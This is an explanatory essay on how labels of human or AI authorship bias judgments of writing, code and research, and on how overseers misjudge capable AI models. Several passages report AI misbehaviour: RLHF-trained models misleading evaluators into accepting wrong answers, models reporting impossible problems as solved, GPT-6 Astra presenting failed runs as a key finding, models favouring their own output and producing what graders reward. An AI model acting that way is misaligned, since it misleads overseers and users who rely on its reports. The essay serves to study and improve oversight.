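In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same dull story 99 times. A man gets on a bus, argues with another passenger and later gets advice about his clothes from a friend. Each telling is in a different style, such as a sonnet, a dream or a torrent of abuse.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one, they had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story from a brief instruction, such as to turn it into science fiction. They then showed 556 people five pairs each, made up of the translated exercise and GPT-4's version, and asked which better matched the named style.

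One group saw no information about the authors. Another saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". A third group saw the same labels swapped. Thirteen AI models also did the task, three times each. The table shows how often the evaluators chose GPT-4's version:

| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
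| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages behind the last two rows are identical and only the labels differ, so subtracting one row from the other gives the label effect:

people: 61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 percentage points

AI models: 64.1 − 29.8 = 34.3 percentage points

Queneau would have narrowly won this contest with the authors' names showing, and GPT-4 would have narrowly won with the names hidden.

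Most choices did not depend on the labels. Averaged over the true and swapped labels, people picked the passage marked as human about 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the labels. The models did so about 67% of the time, and all 13 showed a larger label effect than people did. Because the two labels always changed places together, the experiment can't show whether evaluators marked the "AI" passage down or the "human" passage up.

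To check whether Queneau's fame as an author accounted for some of the effect, Haverals and Martin compared the labels "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", and then "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The effect stayed about the same size, but they ran these checks only on the AI models, so his fame may still explain part of the 13.7-point effect among people.

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text affected how they judged it long before language models existed. Haverals and Martin cite a 1991 experiment by Gibbs and colleagues in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful if they thought a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them.

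### The same words praised and faulted

The human participants only had to choose, but the models also gave a short reason for each choice, and those reasons often changed with the labels.

In the Cockney exercise, Wright spells the accent phonetically, while GPT-4 mostly uses standard spelling with words like "geezer". With true labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials, and Mistral Medium 3 dismissed it as "standard English with occasional slang". With swapped labels, the models chose the same version in 35 of 39 trials, and Mistral Medium 3 called it "more natural and less forced". Claude Sonnet 4 called Wright's spelling "nearly incomprehensible" when it carried the AI label. People's choices shifted by only about 12 points.

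In a larger experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's exercises with versions written by all 14, and the label effect was 25.8 points. In 5,846 cases, the same model judged the same two passages under both true and swapped labels, and it reversed its choice in 32.5% of them. If the models had changed their choices at random, about half of the changes would have gone against the human label. To produce a label effect of 25.8 points, the choice must have moved towards the human label in roughly 29% of cases and away from it in roughly 3%.

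Haverals and Martin also checked how often each kind of argument switched to supporting a different passage after the swap. Arguments about whether the passages obeyed a formal rule switched in 30% of cases, and arguments about vocabulary and genre switched about as often. Arguments about clarity switched in only 9%. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may justify the choice without revealing what caused it.

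One exercise was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case e, so anyone could check the result. Wright's version contains no e, and GPT-4's contains nine. Yet the models chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 trials when it was labeled as human-written, compared with 11 of 38 when the labels were true. GPT-4o Mini praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'".

People were less forgiving of the errors in GPT-4's lipogram. When the labels were true, 12 of 31 people preferred it, compared with 6 of 33 when the labels were swapped. The drop could be due to chance, but thinking that a human had made the errors evidently did not lead people to excuse them.

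Haverals and Martin suggest that models favor text labeled as human-written because developers train them on human ratings and their training data contains a lot of criticism of AI writing. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Poems that were easy to read

Two poetry experiments had already tested whether readers could tell AI poems from human ones and how authorship labels changed their ratings. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery used poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations. They identified the source correctly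 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and judged the imitations to be human-written more often than the real poems.

Another 696 people then rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, using seven-point scales. Porter and Machery told one group that people had written all the poems, another that AI had generated them all, and a third nothing about who wrote them. The group told that the poems were by AI rated their overall quality 0.81 points lower than the group told they were by people. Across all the groups, however, readers rated the poems that AI had actually generated 1.05 points higher than the human ones.

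If these two effects are additive, correctly labeling every poem would have cut the AI poems' lead to about 0.2 points, hiding most of the readers' preference for them.

Porter and Machery think readers took ease of reading as a sign of human authorship. Nine in ten participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. The subject of an AI poem was usually obvious, whereas T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" compares a newspaper's readers to a field of corn. Participants wrote something like "doesn't make sense" in 144 explanations about human poems and 29 about AI poems. They expected to prefer human poetry, so when they liked a poem, they concluded that a person had written it.

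The ratings fit this explanation. Among readers who were told nothing about the authors, the AI poems were no more likely than the human poems to pass as human once the researchers adjusted for the ratings. These readers rated each poem before judging who wrote it, but they may have formed a view of the author while reading, and that view could have influenced their ratings.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis accepted the explanation but objected to the word "indistinguishable". He points out that nearly all the ChatGPT poems use regular rhymes in four-line stanzas. A simple rule based on rhyme and form distinguishes the AI poems from the human ones with about 88% accuracy. Readers seem to have misinterpreted this clue, since they showed a weak tendency to call a poem human if all its lines rhymed, which was true of 89% of the AI poems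 and only 40% of the human ones.

Davis also noticed that one of the 50 "AI" poems is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing. Anyone who correctly judged that a person had written it was marked wrong.

Davis thinks the AI poems are banal and a real Whitman poem is far better than its imitation, but that a casual reader may reasonably prefer the imitation because it is easier. Davis also suspects that Longfellow or Kipling, who wrote for a wide audience, might have pleased these readers more than the poets chosen.

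He compares the result with one from the 1920s, when the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without the authors' names. The students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne, while some praised what George Orwell later called "spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes. Orwell thought most of the students would have "fallen on their faces" if they had seen Donne's name. If he was right, a label can change how readers rate a poem even when no machine is involved.

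### Trained writers who preferred AI prose

The participants in the poetry experiments were mostly beginners. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, tested 28 trained writers, nearly all graduates or students of creative-writing master's programmes. The writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions and samples. The writers then judged unlabelled pairs of excerpts, leaving out their own work, and preferred the human one in 82.7% of pairs.

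The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the books of 30 living authors. The writers now preferred the AI excerpt in 62% of pairs. With only 90 pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 72%, but the change from the first result is far too large to be chance. The 131 ordinary readers preferred the AI writing both before and after the fine-tuning.

A few weeks later, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers, who learned that they had chosen AI prose. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own expertise. Some began to value writing less for how it reads and more for the process and intention behind it.

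The writers learned who wrote the excerpts only after judging them, so this could not have affected their choices. It made them doubt those choices, although the excerpts had not changed. They had good reason to revise their beliefs about what a machine can write, but being wrong about that does not mean they misjudged the prose. The excerpts were also too short to test plot or structure, so the same writers might not prefer an AI novel.

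Beliefs about the author can affect a rating even when the labels are hidden. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, gave 129 Chinese students two unlabelled passages from versions of the same paper, one written by a student and the other by Wenxin Yiyan, a chatbot from the technology company Baidu. About nine in ten participants correctly identified the AI passage afterwards.

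The AI passage was well organised but cited invented studies, while the student's was vivid but loosely argued. Participants who rated the AI passage higher praised its evidence, apparently without noticing that it was fabricated. Those who preferred the student's passage complained that the AI one lacked reasoning, and they mistook the student's smooth style for logic.

Cun and colleagues conclude that people's opinions of AI's logic affect how they score its arguments. They tested this by surveying another 233 students and found a statistical link between opinions and scores. But the students gave both in the same questionnaire, so either could have influenced the other. The direction of the link is also unclear, because in the paper's table of averages, students who scored the AI passage higher had a lower opinion of AI's logic (3.46) than those who scored it lower (3.76). This contradicts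 the conclusion, unless someone swapped the column headings. The opposite comments on the same passages are better evidence, though they could also come from differences in taste.

### The same code, a less competent engineer

Engineers can judge code by whether it is correct and readable, so a label should affect their ratings less. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code. Some read that its author had used AI, and others read that the author had not.

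The engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower when the code was AI-assisted, but press reports have sometimes misstated this result. The trade publication LeadDev wrote that they rated the code itself 9% worse. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) gives the figures. On an 11-point scale, the average competence rating was 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it. The average rating of the work itself was 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

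The penalty also depended on the engineer and the reviewer. Female engineers lost 0.83 points for using AI, and male engineers lost 0.41. Reviewers who had never adopted the company's AI tool deducted 0.90 points on average, while there was no detectable penalty from those who had adopted it.

Doctors who use AI face a similar penalty. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, clinicians rated a doctor's competence at an average of 5.99 if the doctor did not use AI, 4.94 if the doctor used it to check a decision, and 3.71 if the doctor relied mainly on it.

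The penalty may fade where nearly everyone uses AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The AI label made no detectable difference to their ratings of the code or its author, and the study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the earlier one. Nearly 98% of these engineers used AI to write code, whereas at the company in the earlier experiment, only 41% had tried its AI tool after a year.

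Some reviewers may have missed the label, which appeared in a short description of the code. But at least a few noticed it, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the other code.

Butler and colleagues also varied the author's job title, and that label did change the ratings. Although the reviewers were familiar with AI, they gave the same code lower marks for quality, readability and security when they thought a junior engineer had written it.

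### When a label is fair evidence

These evaluators could rightly reply that authorship is evidence about qualities they cannot see. Suppose that 5% of the references in specialists' reports are false, compared with 20% in reports by AI models. A reader with no time to check the references should trust a report less on learning that AI wrote it. A label can also help a reader estimate how much effort went into a text, or how likely its ideas are to be original.

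Once the reader has checked every reference, the label adds nothing about whether they are real. In general, a label helps an evaluator judge a quality only if

P(quality | work, label) ≠ P(quality | work)

How well a text matches a style depends on its words, and the evaluator can see all of them. Wright's lipogram contains no letter "e" whether it is labeled as human or AI writing, so an AI judge makes a mistake if the label changes its verdict on whether the text follows that rule.

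Evaluators can overlook things even in a short text, though, and someone who can't decide between two passages might use the label to break the tie. This would be sensible if the label usually pointed to the passage they would choose after more thought. But without labels, people chose the human version only 44.7% of the time, and the models chose it 50.6% of the time. Judging by these choices, breaking ties in favor of the passage labeled "human" would be slightly worse than guessing for people and no better than guessing for the models.

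Choices made without labels may also be wrong about style. Queneau's versions may be better, as Wright's lipogram clearly was, in which case the true labels helped. But the evaluators had no way of knowing this, and they followed false labels about as readily as true ones.

The poetry ratings cover some qualities that can depend on who wrote the poem and others that don't. A reader may reasonably find a sad poem less moving after learning that nobody felt the sadness. But readers also rated the rhythm lower when they thought AI had written the poem, even though a poem's rhythm is the same whoever wrote it.

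If AI wrote part of the Python code, the code is weaker evidence of the engineer's own skill, even if the label adds no information about the code's quality. It can therefore make sense to rate the engineer lower and the code the same, which is roughly what the reviewers did.

This reasoning does not justify taking twice as many points from women, since the code was the same. According to Çıtak, reviewers credited female engineers with 35% of the AI-assisted work and male engineers with 40%. They had no evidence for that difference, and it did not account for all of the extra penalty. It is also unclear why a doctor should lose a full point for using AI only to check a decision, since checking may well make the decision safer.

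### From a wrong attribution to a wrong grade

A false label will lead even an evaluator who uses labels sensibly to give a wrong grade. In the Queneau experiment, people chose Queneau's version 52.2% of the time under its true label and 38.5% of the time when the labels were swapped and it was presented as AI-written. Among the AI judges, his share fell from 70.2% to 35.9%. A writer whom a detector wrongly flags could be rated lower in the same way, especially if an AI system grades the text after seeing the detector's result.

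A simple formula gives the average cost to human authors:

average loss = false-positive rate × label effect

If believing that AI wrote a text lowers its rating by 0.8 points out of seven, as it did for the poems, the lecturers who mistook 36% of human texts for AI writing would take an average of 0.29 points off human work. The practised readers in Russell's study, who made this mistake in 5.6% of their verdicts, would take off about 0.04. The whole loss would fall on the misjudged writers, who would each lose 0.8 points. These estimates may be too high, because a reader's own suspicion probably lowers a rating less than a researcher's statement that AI wrote the text.

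Labels also skew ratings of models' writing. GPT-4's versions gained 13.7 points among people and 34.3 among AI judges when they were labeled as human-written instead of AI-written. A model that passes as human may therefore get higher ratings than it would for the same text with the correct label. A developer that tests a model against human writers with the labels visible will probably underestimate the quality of the model's writing.

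Employers and publishers could avoid some of these errors by showing less information about authors. Phyliss Jia Gai, a researcher on the code experiment, argues in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* against forcing employees to disclose AI use, because some will lie and others will avoid useful tools. In the same article, Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre says people should keep disclosing it for now.

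An editor or manager can address both concerns by recording a grade for the work before learning who or what wrote it. They can then consider any AI use in a separate decision about trust, credit or legal rights. This works less well when evaluators can guess the author from the style, as most of Cun's students did.

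## Experts who judge the work of capable AI models

An editor who grades a text before learning who wrote it still has a view of what AI can do. Such views also matter in oversight, where people check, correct and approve what AI systems produce. An overseer usually knows that a machine did the work but can misjudge what a machine can do, as the judge who took Cynthia Clay for a computer did in 1991.

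An overseer who expects too little of a model may reject correct work, or never test the model for a skill it has. One who expects too much may take fluent writing or a single brilliant result as a sign that the model is reliable. A formula gives the effect of both mistakes on the work that gets through:

share of accepted work that is wrong = (1 − q) × w / [q × r + (1 − q) × w]

Suppose a model gets 90% of its work right, and the overseer accepts 95% of the right work and half of the wrong work. Then 5.5% of the accepted work is wrong. If a better model gets 95% right, but the overseer is so impressed that they stop checking and accept everything, 5% of the accepted work is wrong. The new model makes half as many mistakes, but the people who rely on the accepted work hardly benefit.

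Even with the older model, a suspicious overseer who accepts 60% of the correct work and 10% of the wrong work reduces the share of accepted work that is wrong to 1.8%. However, the overseer also rejects 40% of the correct work.

### From one answer to the next

People usually judge what a model can do by trying a few questions and generalising from the answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how they do this. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

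For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to change people's minds. Wrong answers seem to have prompted revisions more often than right ones. A program trained on the survey predicted an average chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Some of the participants' inferences would have been sensible if they had been about a person. Llama-2 70B worked out who was playing where after two footballers swapped positions. Participants then became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle with the positions changed, but it failed. It also calculated a quantity in economics correctly and then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong.

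Vafa and colleagues point out that this kind of inference can make a more capable model less accurate in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, uses it just for that, and gets only right answers. The same user wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

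To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched eight of them. A right answer earned b points, where b is the confidence (from 0 to 1) that the model would be right, and a wrong answer earned α × (1 − b). They then divided the total by the highest possible score. A larger α makes misplaced confidence more costly. These are four of the eight models:

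| Model | Mistakes count the same as right answers (α = 1) | Mistakes count 99 times as much (α = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 came first of the eight models when mistakes counted for little and last when they counted heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The right-hand column is weak evidence for that, since GPT-4 trails GPT-3.5 by only 0.003 in a sample of 500 pairs of questions. It is better evidence that people could barely distinguish the questions each model would get wrong from the ones it would get right. With mistakes weighted so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people's confidence in it on those questions averaged about 62%. For Alpaca,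 a far weaker model, the average was about 61%.

The confidence figures come from the program that imitated the survey's participants, and the participants did not know which model they were judging. The study therefore can't show how people adjust to a model they use every day. All eight models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

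The models of late 2026 are far stronger, but success on one question still predicts success on the next less well than it would for a person. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

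On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

In every family, each of the five models was right at least once in four tries, so they rarely lacked the skill itself. Random errors explain part of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97 to the fourth power). An overseer who tries a question once will nearly always see a right answer, but will learn almost nothing about whether the model can do the job a thousand times without supervision.

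These percentages apply only to a selected set of easy questions. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than with text. Someone overseeing a model should therefore expect fewer lapses in its written work than the 85.8% figure implies, but may need to expect more when it reads charts.

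A single wrong answer can mislead too. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded the questions in several standard tests, including GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Of the GSM8K problems that the median model failed in their original wording, it solved 64% in at least one other wording and 28% in most of the others. Of the problems it had originally solved, it failed 18% in at least one rewording. An overseer who concluded from one failure that the model couldn't do the problem would have been wrong more often than not.

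Experts can also go wrong by assuming that a model that solves standard problems will solve harder ones. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of 52 standard engineering problems, but one of the 11, Claude Sonnet 5, solved only 13 of 25 harder problems. Most of the wrong answers from models in the middle of the ranking were textbook shortcuts. An engineer could recognise these, but might not look for them after watching a model solve nearly all of the standard problems.

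### Work that wins approval

Developers have often trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or a program that predicts their ratings, score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If evaluators can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, this rewards whatever persuades them. Wen and colleagues tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using question answering and programming tasks, and found that RLHF can make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

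In an additional experiment, the model earned a reward only if its answer matched the correct one or its program passed all of its tests. It became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, the training had not rewarded good explanations, so the explanations were unconvincing and evaluators tended to answer "unsure". The first model could win approval for wrong answers and the second struggled to win it for right ones, so approval was not a reliable measure of correctness in either experiment.

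By 2026, AI systems did much of the grading, and they may have the same problem. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one experienced user's impression, not a repeat of Wen's experiment. In the engineering study, models could notice that a problem was impossible and still report it as solved, which is firmer evidence that a confident report is a poor guide.

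An overseer can misjudge a model's work even with an answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) used physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI models. Of the 99 questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would have scored about 84% against this key, and an overseer who trusted the key would have concluded that the model had gaps in its knowledge of physics.

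### Experts on research proposals

There is no answer key for whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, so evaluators have to compare a model's judgment with that of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a test of this kind for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The test kept only the judgments they made with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals with an agreed favourite.

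Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on about 55 of the 92 pairs, or 60%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so even the best model's lead over chance is uncertain. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Random guessing on 92 pairs usually scores between 40% and 60%, so a score slightly under 50% does not prove that a model systematically disagrees with the experts.

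*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) makes the models' failure look less complete. It gives a model a fixed research problem and measures how well the model chooses experiments and learns from the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code. Across eight tasks, the best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

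Both tests are presented as measures of "research taste", yet an overseer who had seen only one of them would badly misjudge the other. The main difference seems to be that the experiments in Sherburn's test produce a score, which the model can use to see how it is doing, while a reader choosing between two untried proposals has no comparable feedback.

An expert's opinion of a model also goes out of date quickly. By Sherburn's measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so an opinion formed six months ago could understate it by a factor of four. Progress was slower when measured by the same models' final scores, which doubled about every 15 months.

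The experts' labels are uncertain. A human researcher disagrees with them on nearly one pair in four, even after Baig and colleagues removed the less certain judgments. If a model noticed a real weakness that every expert had missed, the test would mark it wrong. Experts are not very consistent in fields with much clearer standards either. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study by Messer and colleagues in which 28 people graded computing work with the same marking scheme. The graders hardly agreed with one another, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again.

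Experts can also mistake human research for a machine's. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers scored AI-written proposals and the ideas behind real papers, and guessed the source of each. The real papers scored higher on average. But one reviewer gave a human paper from 2026 an overall score of 25, with zero for soundness, and guessed that an AI had written it. Both AI proposals in the same comparison scored higher, one of them 50.

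The paper described a way to test whether AI research agents secretly sabotage their work. The reviewer may have suspected that a machine wrote it because they disliked the idea, or the suspicion may have led them to mark the idea down. The idea may also be weak. One review is not enough to tell which, but the paper's author would have received a low mark and been mistaken for a machine.

### A staff standard

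Epoch AI, the research group that tested commercial AI-text detectors in June 2026, has also tested whether models could do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results as they would a colleague's work.

The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against concluding that the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

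One of the mistakes would be easy for a trusting overseer to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only its report would have been misled about the tested models and would have overestimated GPT-6 Astra.

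*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. When a company uses a model with this bias to choose between drafts, the model will overrate its own and pass over the human one, even if neither is labelled.

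The results may make the models look less useful than they are. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI removed a task that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one in a single try. The group now partly automates that work. If evaluators remove tasks once a model can do them, the results will cover only the tasks that models still fail. In the November round, two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not to the staff standard.

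### A proof that a program can check

In a few fields, people can judge work without having an opinion of its author. Kelly and colleagues mention an example from 2026, a Lean 4 formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge reported. The original Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The generalised version extends the hypothesis to a family of related functions.

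Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author states every definition and step precisely, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. The kernel has no information about who wrote the proof, so its result is the same whether the author is a famous mathematician, a student or a language model. A human referee might read the same proof more generously because of the author's reputation, or more suspiciously because a machine wrote it.

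The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, however, and that statement could differ from what mathematicians meant. The zeta function is a good illustration. Its best-known definition is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s is a complex number. The sum settles on a value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. If someone carelessly wrote a formal statement that covered only this region, it would be true, because there would be no zeros to lie anywhere else. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but the proof would have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis.

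After Lean has checked a proof, a mathematician still has to read the definitions and the final statement. They must also confirm that the proof uses no extra assumptions, which Lean can list on request. This is much less work than checking the whole argument, and it requires knowing the mathematics but not how language models tend to behave. But the check does not show whether the theorem is interesting or whether the proof helps anyone understand why it is true.

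Most AI output has no formal statement to check, but researchers can sometimes use a measured score instead. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in smaller models, and measured the results with public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results, so a supervisor who underestimated them and insisted on guiding them would have wasted time.

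A benchmark score is weaker evidence than a formal proof, because a method can raise the score without fixing the behaviour the score is meant to measure. The researchers therefore also tested their methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on larger models, and the improvement persisted. People still have to choose what to measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that even untrusted AI systems can take on tasks whose result is an easily verified number, while people decide which numbers are worth improving.

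### If the work is right, does it matter who did it?

Authorship doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, although it can matter in other ways. A proof that Lean's kernel accepts is just as valid if a machine wrote it, and a referee would be wrong to reject it for that reason.

Accountability is one reason it still matters whether a human or a machine judged the work. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that examined 247 students about programs they had submitted, in 546 sittings, saving an estimated 146 hours of human examining. No member of staff was in the room, and nobody reviewed a grade before the system recorded it. Students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code and could change the grade. A student with a wrong grade needs someone who can examine what happened and has the authority to correct it. The university has to know who did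 the grading to know where that responsibility lies.

The quality of a piece of work does not settle whether its author should have produced it that way. The American master's programme that banned AI from its admissions essays could reject an excellent essay for breaking the rule. A coding agent might repair a fault perfectly by opening files it had no right to read. In the programming examination, the university wanted to know whether the student understood the code, even if it was flawless.

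These two replies are about what should happen to the author after the work is judged. They don't change the judgment of whether the work is correct, and an overseer can address them separately.

Shared errors are a different reason to care whether a person or a model did the work, because they affect how likely the work is to be right. A hundred copies of one model may all make the same mistake, while a hundred different human examiners are unlikely to. In the programming examination, 13 of the 23 appeals came from a single recurring error, which the staff corrected for every affected student. When people know that the same system graded everybody, one confirmed mistake gives them a reason to look for others like it.

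A second opinion is also less useful when both checkers make the same errors, as the detectors in Liang's study did. If a model misses 10% of the mistakes in the work it checks, adding an equally good, independent checker would reduce that to 1%, but adding another copy of the model could leave it as high as 10%.

Using a different model should help if it has different weaknesses. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks in unfamiliar code. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, and each scored higher on several of those. Their scores were still correlated (0.42), so an overseer can't treat them as fully independent.

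The more of the work an overseer has checked, the less its authorship matters in judging whether it is correct. An overseer can check nearly all of a Lean proof but much less of a research proposal.

### What graders can do

Blind grading is the most direct protection against the influence of a label. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), annotators ranked four research proposals on each topic, each by a different AI system. A web page hid which system wrote each proposal and shuffled the proposals' positions separately for every annotator and topic. The instructions also warned against favouring a proposal for its length or position. The best reason for blinding is the label effect, which shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and AI judges' choices by 34.3 in the Queneau experiment.

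The models in Epoch AI's trial preferred their own writing, and hiding the label can't stop a model from doing so. A model should therefore not be the only judge of a comparison that includes its own work.

Organisers can learn how often graders misjudge authorship by including items known to come from humans or AI. Huma Shah's control pairs served this purpose in 2008, as did the people whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in person. However, it is hard to guarantee that the human items are really human when they come from online workers, who may secretly use a model.

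The same method can measure how often an overseer accepts bad work. Suppose a company slips 50 pieces of work with known mistakes into an overseer's normal load, and the overseer approves 20 of them. The company's best estimate of w in the formula above is 40%, although the true figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. The company also needs to include work it knows is correct, because an overseer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the flawed pieces alone.

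Organisers should report both how often grades are too low and how often they are too high. Appeals in the programming examination mostly reveal grades that were too low, because students have no good reason to appeal a grade that is too high. The 23 appeals, out of 461 graded results, are therefore weak evidence of how often the system graded too high. Staff could have estimated that by regrading a random sample of results, including those not appealed.

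Graders can also record a quality score before they guess or learn who made the work, though the evidence for this order is indirect. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's trained writers, for example, could not change their choices after learning who had written the excerpts. Scoring first stops graders from lowering a score once they learn who the author is, but a grader who suspects a machine from the first paragraph will still have that suspicion while scoring.

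Grades aren't much use if graders can't agree with one another or with themselves. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* argues that an examiner needs validation whether it is a person or an AI system. Regrading some items without seeing the first mark is an easy way to start. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares AI judges' verdicts on 70 research proposals with those of a human panel, then measures how closely an individual reviewer agrees with the same panel, which gives the AI judges a realistic standard to meet. The comparison is fair only if the panel's result excludes that reviewer, who would otherwise be agreeing partly with themselves.

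Baig and colleagues consider their discussion stage important for getting experts to agree. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also let one confident person persuade the rest. Keeping each expert's scores from before and after the discussion would show how much they changed, but not whether they became more accurate.

Overseers also need to repeat their tests, both on the same model and whenever a new one replaces it. On 80 of the tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, no model earned full marks in all five attempts, so one good attempt would have been a poor reason to stop checking. Retesting can also justify giving a model more work. Epoch AI's staff could hand over part of their chart task only because they had checked whether Fable 5.1 could do it.
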